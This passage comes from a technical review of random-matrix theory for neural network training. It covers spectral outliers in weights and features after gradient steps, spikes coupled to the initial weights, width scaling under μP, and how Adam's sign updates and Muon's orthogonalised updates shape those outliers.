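The kernel matrix K = FFᵀ/N contains the similarity between the features of each pair of inputs. After one step, Ba and colleagues saw an outlier in its spectrum whose eigenvector correlated with the labels. They conjectured that Gaussian equivalence predicts both the outlier and this correlation. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, proved the conjecture for constant learning rates and a class of smooth functions that includes tanh.

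The outlier has to pass two stages. The Gaussian-equivalent features have covariance μ₁²W₁W₁ᵀ + μ₂²I, so a singular value s of the weights becomes an eigenvalue λ = μ₁²s² + μ₂². Let λ₁ be the eigenvalue that comes from the weight outlier s₁. With only n inputs, the kernel matrix reflects a noisy estimate of this covariance, which creates another BBP transition. The outlier survives if

(N/n) · A < 1, where A is the average of λ²/(λ₁ − λ)² over the bulk.

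If every bulk eigenvalue were 1, this would reduce to λ₁ > 1 + √(N/n), the threshold for Johnstone's covariance model. When the outlier survives, the largest eigenvalue of K converges to

(n/N) · λ₁ · [1 + (N/n) · (average of λ/(λ₁ − λ))].

For a tanh network with N = d and a spike of strength 2.03, A is 0.16, so the kernel matrix has an outlier once there are more than 0.16 fresh inputs per neuron. For a spike of strength 1.2, A is 3.3, so the outlier appears only with more than 3.3 fresh inputs per neuron. A weak spike can therefore be visible in the weights but not in the features.

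The theorem also gives the squared cosine between the top eigenvector of K and the fresh labels. After some algebra, it is a product of four factors:

(v̂ᵀβ*)² · (μ₁*²/E[y²]) · (μ₁²s₁²/λ₁) · (1 − (N/n)A).

The first factor is the overlap between the weights' singular vector and the teacher. The other three account for the share of the labels that is linear in x, the noise from the curved part of σ, and the finite number of inputs. In the example with η = 3, N = d, n = 4d and a noiseless linear teacher, the factors are 0.61, 1, 0.99 and 0.96, and their product is 0.57. Nearly all the loss of alignment comes from the first factor. Wang and colleagues also include the label noise in the spike strength, which confirms the correction to Ba and colleagues' formula.

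In a test of the theory on an erf network with 2000 examples, 1600 inputs and 2400 neurons, one eigenvalue left the bulk, at the predicted position. In a second test with a tanh network, the alignment with the labels rose with the number of training examples.

The theorem requires σ″ to average to zero, as it does for any odd σ. Otherwise each feature contains a multiple of h² − 1. The average of h² over the neurons is about ‖x‖²/d, which varies slightly between inputs. This variation can give the kernel matrix an outlier that tracks the length of the inputs, even in an untrained network.

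Wang and colleagues apply the same theory to outliers already in the input data, such as those from a few distinct clusters. As the data pass through random layers, outliers can drop into the bulk but no new ones appear. The alignment with the original clusters also shrinks at every layer, though less when the layers are wider.

### One weight direction, several feature directions

To fit a curved function, the network needs a step large enough for the curvature of σ to matter. Let t = β·x/‖β‖ be the component of a new input along the learned direction. The step changes neuron i's value h by θaᵢt, where θ is the spike strength, and a Taylor expansion gives

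σ(h + θaᵢt) = σ(h) + σ′(h) · θaᵢt + ½σ″(h) · (θaᵢt)² + …

As with the slopes in the gradient, we can replace each derivative by its average over h and treat the rest as noise. The average of the k-th derivative is k! times c_k, the k-th Hermite coefficient of σ. The k-th term is then

c_k θᵏ · tᵏ · aᵢᵏ.

Each term in the expansion is the product of a number that depends only on the input and a number that depends only on the neuron, so across all inputs and neurons it forms a rank-one matrix. Different powers give different matrices. For example, the linear term moves neurons with opposite output weights in opposite directions, while the quadratic term moves them in the same direction. A rank-one change in the weights therefore produces a higher-rank change in the features.

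Compared with the untrained features, the k-th term has an operator norm of order √N · (θ/√N)ᵏ. With a constant learning rate, the linear term is therefore comparable to the bulk and all the others vanish. If η grows as nᵅ, the k-th term outgrows the bulk once α exceeds (k − 1)/(2k). Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, prove that the features gain ℓ spikes when

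(ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ) < α < ℓ/(2ℓ + 2).

| Spikes ℓ | Range of α | Functions of t | Range of nᵅ for n = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/4 | t | 1 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 1/4 to 1/3 | t, t² | 5.6 to 10 |
| 3 | 1/3 to 3/8 | t, t², t³ | 10 to 13.3 |

The ranges get narrower and accumulate at α = 1/2. In each range, the top ℓ left singular vectors of F, which assign a number to each input, span the same space as the listed functions. The count assumes that the coefficients c₁ to c_ℓ are all nonzero. A tanh network has no t² spike because tanh is odd, and a ReLU network has no t³ spike because ReLU(h) is h/2 plus the even function |h|/2.

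Moniri and colleagues simulated a ReLU network, shifted to have mean zero, with n = 1000, N = 500 and d = 300. The learning rate was n^0.29, about 7.4, which is in the range for two spikes. The teacher was the sum of the first two Hermite polynomials, H₁ + H₂, along one direction, with label noise of variance 0.5. Two singular values of the feature matrix lay outside the bulk, and their left singular vectors aligned with t and t². This agrees with the theorem, but a growth rate can't be tested at a single network size. At n = 1000, the quadratic term should outgrow the bulk by a factor of n^0.08, which is only 1.7, so the constants that the theorem ignores matter about as much as the exponent.

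### How much the extra spikes lower the error

Moniri and colleagues also prove that replacing F by the untrained features plus the ℓ spikes leaves the limiting errors unchanged, which lets them calculate the gain. Write ρ for the overlap μ₁*²/‖β‖² between β and β*, and c₂* for the teacher's second Hermite coefficient. In this notation, the training loss, including the ridge penalty, falls by

λ(n/N) · m₂ · μ₁*²ρ

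with one spike, and by a further

λ(n/N) · m₁ · (4/3)c₂*²ρ²

with two. The positive constants m₁ and m₂ depend on σ, the penalty and the shape of the network, but not on the teacher. The test error falls by a sum of the same form with other constants.

Sampling noise in β therefore affects the quadratic part more than the linear part. If β is off by some angle, a linear function of t captures a share ρ of the teacher's linear part, while a quadratic function of t captures only a share ρ² of the quadratic part. The teacher's quadratic part has variance 2c₂*², so t could explain at most 2c₂*²ρ². The actual gain is a third smaller, (4/3)c₂*²ρ², because the spike is proportional to t² rather than t² − 1 and the network has no constant term to remove the mean.

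To isolate the quadratic gain, Moniri and colleagues compared two sets of labels at the same network size: H₁ plus noise of variance 1, and H₁ + H₂/√2 without noise. Both have the same linear part and the same total variance, so with one spike the theory predicts the same gain for both. The errors fell together for α below 1/4. They separated between 1/4 and 1/3, as the network began to fit the quadratic part of the second set. Here ρ is 0.63 and ρ² is 0.39, so the network still cannot fit most of the quadratic part.

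In the limit, the error is constant within each range of α and drops at the boundaries between ranges. Moniri and colleagues caution that convergence to this limit can be slow. They leave open what happens at the boundaries and at α = 1/2.

### The largest useful learning rate

When η is of order √N, every power of t contributes at the same order, so the list of spikes is infinite. The remainder of the update also changes the bulk, so the features can no longer be described as an unchanged bulk plus a few outliers.

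The first result for this case is an upper bound on the error by Ba and colleagues. Suppose many neurons have nearly the same output weight. After the step each of them computes σ(h + κt) with the same κ = θaᵢ, but with its own random h. Averaging over the group removes the randomness and leaves the smooth curve

m(t) = E[σ(z + κt)], with z a standard Gaussian.

Let τ* be the mean squared difference between this curve and the teacher, at the κ that minimizes it. Ba and colleagues prove that, with a suitably small penalty, the error is at most 10τ* plus terms that vanish as n/d grows. If both σ and the teacher are the function erf, the curve matches the teacher exactly at κ = √3, so the error shrinks in proportion to d/n. For a tanh network and a tanh teacher, the error falls below that of the best linear predictor when n/d is large enough. For many other pairs, the bound is too loose to show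 whether one step beats a linear predictor.

Cui and colleagues (2024) replaced the bound with a formula for the error. In their spiked random-features model, which sets all the output weights equal, the step also raises the variance of the random part of the weights, from 1/d to c/d, with

c = 1 + (η²/N) · Var(σ′) · E[y²] · d/n.

In the tanh example with η = √N and n = 4d, c is 1.024.

The key step is a conditional version of Gaussian equivalence. Among inputs with the same t, the features are again linear plus noise, but the coefficients now depend on t:

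σ(W₁x) ≈ m₀(t) · **1** + m₁(t) · Wx + m₂(t) · z.

Here **1** is the vector of ones, W is the random part of the weights, and m₀ is the smooth curve m from before. The features can therefore express curved functions of t, but only linear functions of the other input directions.

If the first batch is very large, β points exactly along β*. For a teacher σ*(t), the formula for the error then simplifies to the average over t of

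[σ*(t) − p₀m₀(t) − p₁t·m₁(t)]² + q₁m₁(t)² + q₂m₂(t)².

The four numbers describe the fitted second layer. The first, p₀, is proportional to the sum of the layer's weights, and p₁ measures how strongly the layer uses t through the random weights. The other two, q₁ and q₂, measure how much the layer picks up from the other input directions and from the noise z. The four numbers solve a closed system of equations that depends on n/d, N/d and the penalty.

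Because of the squared bracket, the error after one step cannot fall below the error of the best fit to the teacher by a combination of m₀(t) and t·m₁(t), whatever the penalty and the amount of data for the second layer. Without a spike, m₀ and m₁ are constants, so the best fit is a straight line. A spike makes both functions curved, with shapes that depend on the learning rate. Cui and colleagues tested a tanh network with 2000 inputs on a sine teacher, for which the best linear predictor has an error of 0.064. Random features had an error well above this value, while a network trained for one step had an error below it.

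Varying the output weights gives the second layer more functions of t to combine, because each distinct value gives a different κ and therefore its own pair of functions. With k distinct values, the second layer can combine up to 2k functions. For an erf network with equal output weights, m₀ is a single S-shaped curve. With two different values, the network can subtract one S-shaped curve from another and fit functions that rise and fall.

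### What a finite batch does to the bulk

Cui and colleagues derived their formula with the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is often accurate but not rigorous. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) proved the formula in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* and extended it to output weights with any finite number of distinct values. The proof requires an odd σ and a first batch that grows faster than d by a factor of at least a small power of d. With that much data, sampling noise vanishes from the spike, and the random part of the weights keeps its original distribution.

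If the first batch is only proportional to d, the random part is no longer the same in every direction. For odd σ, the covariance of a neuron's weights gains a term proportional to

(η²/N) · (d/n) · (1/n) · Σₖ yₖ²xₖxₖᵀ,

so inputs with large labels leave a trace in the bulk as well as in the spike. Cui and colleagues replace the true covariance by a multiple of the identity with the same average variance. When η = √N and n = 4d, the step raises the average variance by only 2.4 per cent, so the simplification should cost little there. This may be why their formula matched simulations of the original network closely. It should matter more with larger learning rates or smaller batches.

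Dandi, Pesce and colleagues also calculate the spectrum of the features. In their example, training widens the bulk and lengthens its tail. They suggest this is because the separate spikes described by Moniri and colleagues multiply as α approaches 1/2 and some merge with the bulk. A few eigenvalues still lie far outside the bulk, at a distance that grows with d. There is one for each distinct output weight, and they come from the averages m₀(t). The number of feature outliers here therefore depends on how the second layer was initialised, and is not a count of the functions the network has learned.

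### Teachers with more than one direction

After one gradient step with n proportional to d, the network learns nonlinear functions of only one direction, even at the largest learning rate. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* proved this in 2023, including for teachers that depend on several directions. The learned direction is that of the teacher's linear part.

For the teacher y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two coordinates of the input, the linear part points along s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. With r = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the product x₁x₂ equals (s² − r²)/2. After one large step, a network with a suitable σ can fit the s² term, but the r² term acts like label noise. The network therefore can't fit half of the product's variance, no matter how many fresh examples the second layer is trained on.

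## What changes when the update depends on the weights it is added to?

When an update depends on W₀, the outlier threshold from the independent-spike theorem can be too high or too low. Some coupled spikes produce an outlier at less than half the threshold strength, and others produce none at twice that strength.

In a toy case, W₀ is a square Gaussian matrix and v is a fixed unit vector, so W₀v has length about 1. If u is the direction of W₀v and the update is the spike θuvᵀ, the new matrix W maps v to W₀v + θu. These two terms point the same way, so the output has length about 1 + θ, and the largest singular value of W is at least that. At θ = 2, the largest singular value is therefore at least about 3, while the formula for independent spikes gives 2.5.

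We can also find the exact value. Choose coordinates in which v is the first input axis, so that the update changes only the first column of W₀. The other columns are noise unrelated to the first, so the distribution of the singular values depends only on the first column's length. With an independent spike, that length is √(1 + θ²), by the earlier Pythagorean argument. Here it is 1 + θ, the same as for an independent spike of strength

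√((1 + θ)² − 1) = √(θ² + 2θ).

At θ = 2 this effective strength is 2.83, which puts the outlier at 3.18. An outlier appears once θ² + 2θ exceeds 1, so the threshold for θ is 0.41 instead of 1. Johnstone's covariance model gives the same result. W equals W₀(I + θvvᵀ), which is that model with a true eigenvalue of (1 + θ)², and for a square matrix an outlier appears once this eigenvalue exceeds 2. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) derives the model's threshold as a special case of a more general formula.

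With the opposite sign, the update W₀ − θuvᵀ changes the column's length to |1 − θ|, and an outlier appears only when θ exceeds 2.41. At θ = 2, the update turns W₀v into −W₀v. This is the same as reflecting the input before applying W₀, so no singular value changes, even though the update's operator norm is as large as W₀'s.

| Spike strength θ | Independent spike | u along W₀v | u opposite to W₀v |
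|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 (no outlier) | 2.01 | 2 (no outlier) |
| 1 | 2 (no outlier) | 2.31 | 2 (no outlier) |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.18 | 2 (no outlier) |
| 3 | 3.33 | 4.13 | 2.31 |

The same argument works for any u that depends on W₀ only through W₀v. The squared effective strength is then θ² + 2θ(uᵀW₀v), where the second term corrects for the coupling. In the earlier two-by-two determinant, the mixed term C, which contains both u and W₀v, shrank to zero because the update was independent of W₀. In the toy case, C converges to φ(z)² instead.

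### Which signals have passed through W₀

Whether a real update is coupled to W₀ depends on where its two vectors come from. In the first step of a two-layer network, the forward signal is the input x, which does not depend on W₀. The backward signal depends on W₀ through the slopes σ′(W₀x), but their variation mostly cancels, as shown earlier, so the update is close to ημ₁aβᵀ. If a is independent of W₀ and the initial output is small, the independent-spike theorem applies.

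If the initial output is as large as the labels, the residuals make the update depend on W₀ by adding the term −ημ₁²aaᵀW₀, which opposes the existing weights. One factor of μ₁ comes from the slopes and the other from the initial output. By the toy argument applied to rows instead of columns, this term lowers the squared effective strength from θ² to θ² − 2ημ₁². For a square tanh layer with η = 3, a noiseless linear teacher and unlimited data, θ is 2.12. The outlier is then at 2.18, whereas treating the spike as independent of W₀ would give 2.60.

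In the first step, a hidden layer's update also depends on the layer's initial weights only through the slopes, even though the layer has random matrices on both sides. Consider the middle matrix W in the network f(x) = aᵀσ(Wσ(Vx)). Its forward signal σ(Vx) comes from below and its backward signal starts from a, above, so neither has been multiplied by W₀.

Theorists relied on this kind of independence long before they studied outliers. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) describes the gradient independence assumption, which treats the Wᵀ in the backward pass as a fresh matrix, independent of the W in the forward pass. The assumption is false, but calculations that use it agree with simulations of wide networks. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) proves that it gives the correct neural tangent kernel at initialisation if the output weights are random and the rest of the network doesn't depend on them.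 The kernel is an average over many neurons, so this theorem alone does not determine where an outlier lies.

The second step differs from the first because both vectors of its spike contain a term multiplied by W₀ or its transpose. The first update to V has an output direction that contains W₀ᵀg, where g is the backward signal, so the next forward signal into W also contains W₀ᵀg. The first update to a contains the hidden activations, so the next backward signal contains W₀ times the old forward signal.

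The toy case arises directly when both layers of a two-layer network are trained. The first step changes the second-layer weights a by a multiple of W₀β. If β changes little between steps, the second update to W₀ contains a positive multiple of W₀ββᵀ, which is the aligned spike from the table. How much this matters depends on how fast the second layer learns.

### Coupled spikes in recurrent networks

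Neuroscientists met the same problem in recurrent networks, whose neurons feed their activity back to one another through a square matrix. The eigenvalues of that matrix determine whether small activity grows or dies out. Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, added a rank-one matrix mnᵀ to a random matrix J with eigenvalues in a disc of radius g. They showed that every outlier eigenvalue λ satisfies

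λ = c₀ + c₁/λ + c₂/λ² + …, with cₖ = nᵀJᵏm.

If m and n are independent of J, every coefficient except c₀ vanishes and there is at most one outlier eigenvalue, at nᵀm. If they depend on J, a rank-one update can produce several. For example, if c₁ = 1.44 and all other coefficients are zero, there are outliers at 1.2 and −1.2, whereas the theory for the independent case predicts none. A rank-one update can still push at most one singular value above the edge.

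Coupling also reduces the norm an update needs to create an outlier. To place one at λ, an independent update needs a norm of at least λ, but the best coupled update needs only √(λ² − g²). With λ = 1.2 and g = 0.8, that is 0.89. The required norm grows exponentially with the number of outliers, though, so one update can't create many of them.

Here n was constructed by hand. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2020) instead studies networks trained by gradient descent. The changes to the connections were still close to low rank, although nothing forced them to be. In a simplified linear version, this low-rank structure explains why random starting connections speed up learning.

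### Correlation and response functions

Lauditi and colleagues give a general result for singular values, in which training itself generates the spikes. After S spikes the matrix is

W = W₀ + (1/d) · (g(1)x(1)ᵀ + … + g(S)x(S)ᵀ),

where x(t) and g(t) are the forward and backward vectors of spike t, scaled so that their entries have constant size, and g(t) includes the learning rate. The spikes may depend on W₀ through two sets of vectors, χ(t) = W₀x(t) and ξ(t) = W₀ᵀg(t)/γ. Each entry of g(t) must be a function of the same entry of the χ's, and each entry of x(t) a function of the same entry of the ξ's. This describes a wide network well, because a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

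The method is dynamical mean-field theory, which comes from the physics of disordered materials. It replaces a large system of interacting parts with one typical part driven by random noise, whose statistics must match the averages over the whole system. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) introduces it for systems with fixed random interactions, where it becomes exact as the number of parts goes to infinity. For a weight matrix, the parts are the neurons it connects.

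Two correlation functions describe the spikes. C^g(t, s) is the average of gᵢ(t)gᵢ(s) over neurons, and C^x(t, s) is the same average for the forward vectors. These functions determine the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, which are all the classical theorem requires.

The response function R^g(t, s) is the average change in gᵢ(t) when the random part of χᵢ(s) rises slightly, divided by the size of that rise. It measures how strongly spike t depends on the result of applying W₀ to the forward vector of spike s. R^x(t, s) is defined the same way, with the forward vectors in place of g and ξ in place of χ.

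Response functions are needed because a signal that returns to W₀ meets weights it has already met. For a fresh vector x, W₀x is pure Gaussian noise. But if x = W₀ᵀg, then W₀x = W₀W₀ᵀg. For a square W₀, the matrix W₀W₀ᵀ averages to the identity, so the result is noise plus a copy of g. In general,

χ(t) = Gaussian noise + Σₛ R^x(t, s)g(s)

for a square matrix, with a similar equation for ξ. The noise terms have covariances C^x and C^g, and these depend in turn on the x's and g's, so all the equations must be solved together.

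### The determinant

The first level of the theory solves those equations to find the spikes, and the second finds the singular values. For the second level, Lauditi and colleagues introduce a probe, an extra vector that evolves under WᵀW in a fictitious time separate from training time. The probe's average response gives the bulk, which still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. The outliers are the isolated singular values at which the overlaps between the probe and the spikes become infinite.

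Each spike has four unknowns, which are the probe's overlaps with x(t) and g(t) and its responses to the noise in ξ(t) and χ(t). For S spikes, these unknowns satisfy 4S linear equations, and the outliers lie where the determinant of this system vanishes outside the bulk. The classical calculation has only the two overlaps per spike.

If all response functions are zero, the equations for the two extra unknowns separate from the rest and a 2S by 2S determinant remains. For one spike in a square matrix, the condition becomes

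1/φ(z)² = C^xC^g.

The right side is θ², so this is the classical condition φ = 1/θ. With several spikes, the eigenvalues of the matrix product C^xC^g replace θ². These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of the total update.

If only the backward vector is coupled, the condition for one spike works out to

1/φ(z)² = C^x(C^g + 2R^g).

In the toy case, C^x = 1, C^g = θ² and R^g = θ, so the general result gives θ² + 2θ, which matches the column argument. The response function R^g provides exactly the correction needed for the coupling.

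The determinant also confirms that, when the initial output is small, the classical formula holds for the first step at every layer, including the hidden ones. In that step, the backward signal at neuron i is zᵢσ′(hᵢ), where zᵢ comes from the layers above and has mean zero. Its response function is the average of zᵢσ″(hᵢ), which vanishes because zᵢ is independent of hᵢ. The forward response is zero because x has not passed back through W₀. The coupling enters in later steps.

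### Two toy models

Lauditi and colleagues introduce the method with two symmetric toy models in their appendices. The first adds a fixed spike θvvᵀ to a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2. The probe's overlap with v becomes infinite at θ + 1/θ, so the method recovers the classical outlier position and the threshold θ = 1. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) gives the classical rule for any symmetric noise matrix and states that v must be independent of the noise.

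In the second model, the matrix generates its own spikes. A vector v(t) evolves as dv/dt = −M(t)v, where M(t) is the sum of a random symmetric matrix M₀ and a learned part that grows in proportion to vvᵀ. This learning rule is called anti-Hebbian because it damps the activity that produced it, whereas a Hebbian rule reinforces that activity.

At first v grows fastest along the eigenvectors of M₀ with the most negative eigenvalues. In the extreme case where v was exactly an eigenvector with eigenvalue −2, adding θvvᵀ would move that eigenvalue to θ − 2 and leave the others unchanged. The strength θ would then have to exceed 4 to push the eigenvalue past the upper edge at 2, compared with 1 if v were independent of M₀.

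Lauditi and colleagues simulated 200 steps of length 0.05. Several eigenvalues left the bulk, and these matched the zeros of the predicted determinant. Because v follows a linear equation in this model, the simulation tests how the theory handles coupling but not nonlinearity.

### The BBP time and a test on a tanh network

During training, spikes accumulate until an outlier appears. Lauditi and colleagues define the BBP time as the smallest number of steps after which the determinant has a zero outside the bulk. Suppose each step adds strength 0.3 in the same direction to a square matrix. The BBP time is 4 steps if the spike is independent of W₀, 2 if it is aligned as in the toy case, and 9 if it is aligned with the opposite sign. The BBP time depends on the coupling between the spike and W₀ as well as on the learning rate. As with a single step, learning can begin before there is an outlier.

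The main test for nonlinear networks used a tanh network with three hidden layers and starting weights of unit variance before scaling. It had only 10 inputs, and the target depended on a single direction β of the input:

y = β·x + ½(β·x)².

The network was trained by gradient descent. The theory predicted how the similarities between hidden activations changed during training, and the determinant then gave the largest singular values of the hidden weight matrices. Both predictions closely matched the trained network. A second test used a network with two hidden layers, trained on fresh minibatches. Its top singular value changed irregularly because the batches were random, and the theory reproduced those changes from the sequence of batches.

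These tests check the coupled theory well beyond the first step, but on small problems. Lauditi and colleagues show the agreement as overlaid curves but don't include an independent-spike formula's predictions for comparison, so the plots don't show how large the correction for coupling was.

### Width and the learning rate

The theory can also predict how outliers depend on a network's width N. Lauditi and colleagues compare two scaling rules, the maximal update parameterisation (μP) and the NTK parameterisation. μP divides the output by rN, where r is a constant called the richness, and raises the learning rate to compensate. The NTK parameterisation divides the output by √N.

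The comparison uses deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers, and keeps N, d and n in fixed proportion. In the first update to a square hidden matrix, the spike strength is proportional to r. Under μP, r is the same at every width. The NTK parameterisation is equivalent to letting r shrink as 1/√N, so quadrupling the width at a fixed learning rate roughly halves the spike strength. In a wide enough network, the spike falls below the threshold. The network can still fit the data, because many small changes add up in the output, but its hidden features barely change.

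In the calculations, outliers under μP appeared after a similar number of steps at every width and then grew almost identically, whereas under the NTK parameterisation their growth depended strongly on width. The match under μP is not perfect, partly because the network's initial output couples the first update to W₀. Relative to the labels, this output has size about 1/(r√γ), where γ is the ratio of width to input dimension, so the effect is stronger in narrow networks. A larger r reduces it, and the curves for different widths move closer together as r increases.

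This is useful because engineers often tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest curvature of the loss exceeds 2, and the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel controls this curvature. For a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, each kernel eigenvalue is a scaled squared singular value of the first layer plus a constant that depends on the output weights. An outlier in the first layer's weights therefore limits how large the learning rate can be.

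Lauditi and colleagues found that the largest stable learning rate varied only weakly with width under μP, as the predicted top eigenvalue implied, but varied a lot under the NTK parameterisation. This supports μP's main claimed advantage in linear networks, but the width comparison did not include nonlinear ones.

### Where the theory applies

For nonlinear networks, the theory requires the width to go to infinity while the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed, so it can't describe how a network of moderate width differs from a wider one. For linear networks, the width, input dimension and amount of data can grow together, but the number of steps and the number of outputs must stay fixed. The derivation uses a path integral, a standard but non-rigorous tool of physics, so the general result is not a proven theorem like Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's.

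Taking many steps can matter a great deal. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) train both layers of a two-layer network on one fresh example at a time, for a number of steps proportional to the input dimension. Their equation for the first layer contains a matrix that acts as a response function, because it measures how each update responds to the layer's current outputs. One part of this matrix shrinks the existing weights, as the opposed spike does in the toy case.

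In a simulation with 1000 inputs, 1000 ReLU neurons and 2000 steps, the part of the weights perpendicular to the teacher's direction had a top singular value of about 8, compared with an edge of 2 at the start. The proofs don't cover ReLU because they assume a smooth nonlinearity, but the simulation shows that many small, coupled updates can produce a large outlier outside the teacher's direction.

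Computation time also limits this method. Solving the determinant condition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of spikes, and must be repeated for many trial values of z. In a nonlinear network, every example in every batch contributes its own spike, because the activation function's slope differs between examples. A run of 1000 steps with batches of 128 examples therefore has 128,000 spikes, and the determinant has 512,000 rows. A linear network needs much less computation because each batch contributes only one spike per output, so 1000 steps with a single output need 4000 rows.

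## Do Adam, sign updates and Muon create the same outliers?

If the first gradient were exactly rank one, gradient descent, Adam and Muon would each add a single spike to the weights. The spikes would differ in strength, and Adam's would also have different directions. A real gradient has a remainder besides its rank-one part, and with that remainder Adam's first step still contains a strong spike, while Muon's may produce no outlier. Each optimiser applies a function to the gradient and adds the result to W₀, so the outliers depend on what that function does to the gradient's singular values and vectors.

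### Adam's first step is a matrix of signs

Adam, long the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's slope and another of its squared slope. It moves the weight by the learning rate η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. At the first step, after the usual correction for starting the averages at zero, they equal g and g², where g is the weight's slope. Their ratio is g/|g|, so every weight moves by η in a direction set only by the sign of its slope.

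If the gradient is a multiple of aβᵀ, the sign of each entry is sign(aᵢ) · sign(βⱼ). The matrix of signs therefore has rank one too, and the update is

ΔW = η · sign(a) sign(β)ᵀ, with strength θ = η√(Nd).

In a square layer θ = ηN, so an outlier appears once the learning rate η exceeds 1/N. For N = 1000 the threshold is 0.001, which is a common default for Adam. At η = 0.002 the outlier is at 2.5, although each weight has changed by only about 6 per cent of its typical size. In a layer 4000 wide, the default of 0.001 gives a spike of strength 4. To keep the outlier in the same place as N grows, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/N.

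The spike's strength doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Random labels would give a spike as strong as informative ones, so we can infer little from the outlier's position beyond the learning rate and the layer's shape.

The directions also change. If the coordinates of β look Gaussian, sign(β) has an overlap of only 2/π = 0.64 with β. Whether this is harmful depends on the teacher. The table uses a noiseless linear teacher with n = 4d and d = 1000.

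| Coordinates of β* | Overlap of β with β* | Overlap of sign(β) with β* |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| All of equal size | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Only one nonzero | 0.80 | 0.001 |

Taking signs removes most of the sampling noise when the coordinates have equal size, because the noise gives only about 2 per cent of them the wrong sign. But if only one of the 1,000 coordinates matters, a sign step moves the other 999 just as far. Rotating the inputs would change the result of a sign step, whereas gradient descent and Muon work the same way in any coordinates.

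Adam by itself doesn't spread a spike over more directions. In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, Liu (2026) proves that if every gradient is a multiple of the same rank-one matrix, all of Adam's updates stay rank one. The heavy-tailed spectra that can follow repeated Adam steps therefore require gradients that change in more than scale.

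### When the remainder is comparable to the spike entry by entry

Liu also states a lemma for the first step, which gives the strength η√(Nd) when the gradient's remainder is small in operator norm. That condition is not enough to establish the exact constant, because the sign function acts on each entry separately, and the remainder that Ba and colleagues bound in operator norm is not small entry by entry.

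We can work out what survives. Both parts of the gradient contain the factor aᵢ, so each entry is proportional to aᵢ(μ₁βⱼ + rᵢⱼ), where rᵢⱼ comes from the variation in the slopes. This variation flips the sign mainly where βⱼ is close to zero. Averaged over neurons, the sign of the bracket is

mⱼ = 2Φ(μ₁βⱼ/τ) − 1,

where τ is the standard deviation of rᵢⱼ and Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. The sign matrix is therefore sign(a)mᵀ plus noise with mean zero. If s is the ratio of the typical size of μ₁βⱼ to τ, the spike keeps a fraction

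√((2/π) · arcsin(s²/(1 + s²)))

of the strength it would have without the remainder. In the earlier tanh example with N = d = n = 1000, s is about 2.7 and the fraction is 0.83, so the threshold rises from 0.001 to about 0.0012. For ReLU the fraction is 0.68. The flipped signs add noise whose operator norm is only a few per cent of the spike's, if we treat the flips as independent.

The remainder improves the spike's input direction. With tanh, m has an overlap of 0.82 with β, compared with 0.64 for sign(β), because coordinates near zero no longer get a full-sized update on every neuron.

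*Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices* (2023) gives a more general result for rectangular matrices in which noise dominates nearly every entry. Applying a function to each entry multiplies the spike by a constant and leaves the threshold at γ^(1/4). For the signs of Gaussian noise the constant is √(2/π), or 0.80, so a spike in the gradient must be 25 per cent above the usual threshold to produce an outlier in the sign matrix.

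For some functions this constant is zero. Guionnet, Ko and colleagues (2023) show in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Non-Linear Wigner Spiked Models* that, for symmetric matrices, the spike then enters through a higher power, and its strength must grow with the matrix size N for it to be visible. If the function squares the entries, the required strength is of order N^(1/4). Moniri and Hassani (2024) find the same exponents in *Signal-Plus-Noise Decomposition of Nonlinear Spiked Random Matrix Models*, but their formula uses derivatives of the function, so it doesn't directly cover the sign function. Adam's denominator contains squared slopes, so a weak spike in a noisy gradient hardly shows there and reaches the update through the numerator. Lee and Lee (2025) prove in *Fluctuations of the largest eigenvalues of transformed spiked Wigner matrices* that the top eigenvalue still has Gaussian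 fluctuations above the new threshold and Tracy–Widom fluctuations below it.

### Muon gives every direction the same strength

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts on singular values instead of entries. It replaces a running average of the gradients, whose singular value decomposition is USVᵀ, with the polar factor UVᵀ. This keeps the singular vectors and sets every nonzero singular value to 1.

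For an exactly rank-one gradient, Muon's update is a spike of strength η along the gradient's own directions. In a square layer, the outlier appears at η = 1. This is a thousand times Adam's threshold for N = 1000, but only because η scales the two updates differently.

Suppose instead that the gradient has three nonzero singular values, 5, 2 and 0.5. Gradient descent with η = 0.4 adds spikes of strength 2, 0.8 and 0.2, and only the first produces an outlier. Muon with η = 2 adds three spikes of strength 2, which produce three outliers near 2.5. Because the spikes are equally strong, the singular vectors of W₁ don't identify their separate directions. A gradient from ten examples would give ten equal spikes, even if one direction dominated it before orthogonalisation.

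With a full-rank gradient there is no longer a fixed number of spikes. However small the remainder's singular values are, exact orthogonalisation raises them all to 1. The update to a square layer is then ηQ with Q orthogonal, and the leading direction has no more weight than the other 999. If Q is unrelated to W₀, adding it widens the whole bulk. By the rules of free probability for sums of unrelated matrices, the new upper edge is

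w · (1 + 1/(w² − η²)), with w² = η² + ½ + ½√(1 + 8η²).

| η | Top singular value after a rank-one update of strength η | Bulk edge after a full-rank update ηQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 (no outlier) | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2 (no outlier) | 2.60 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.52 |

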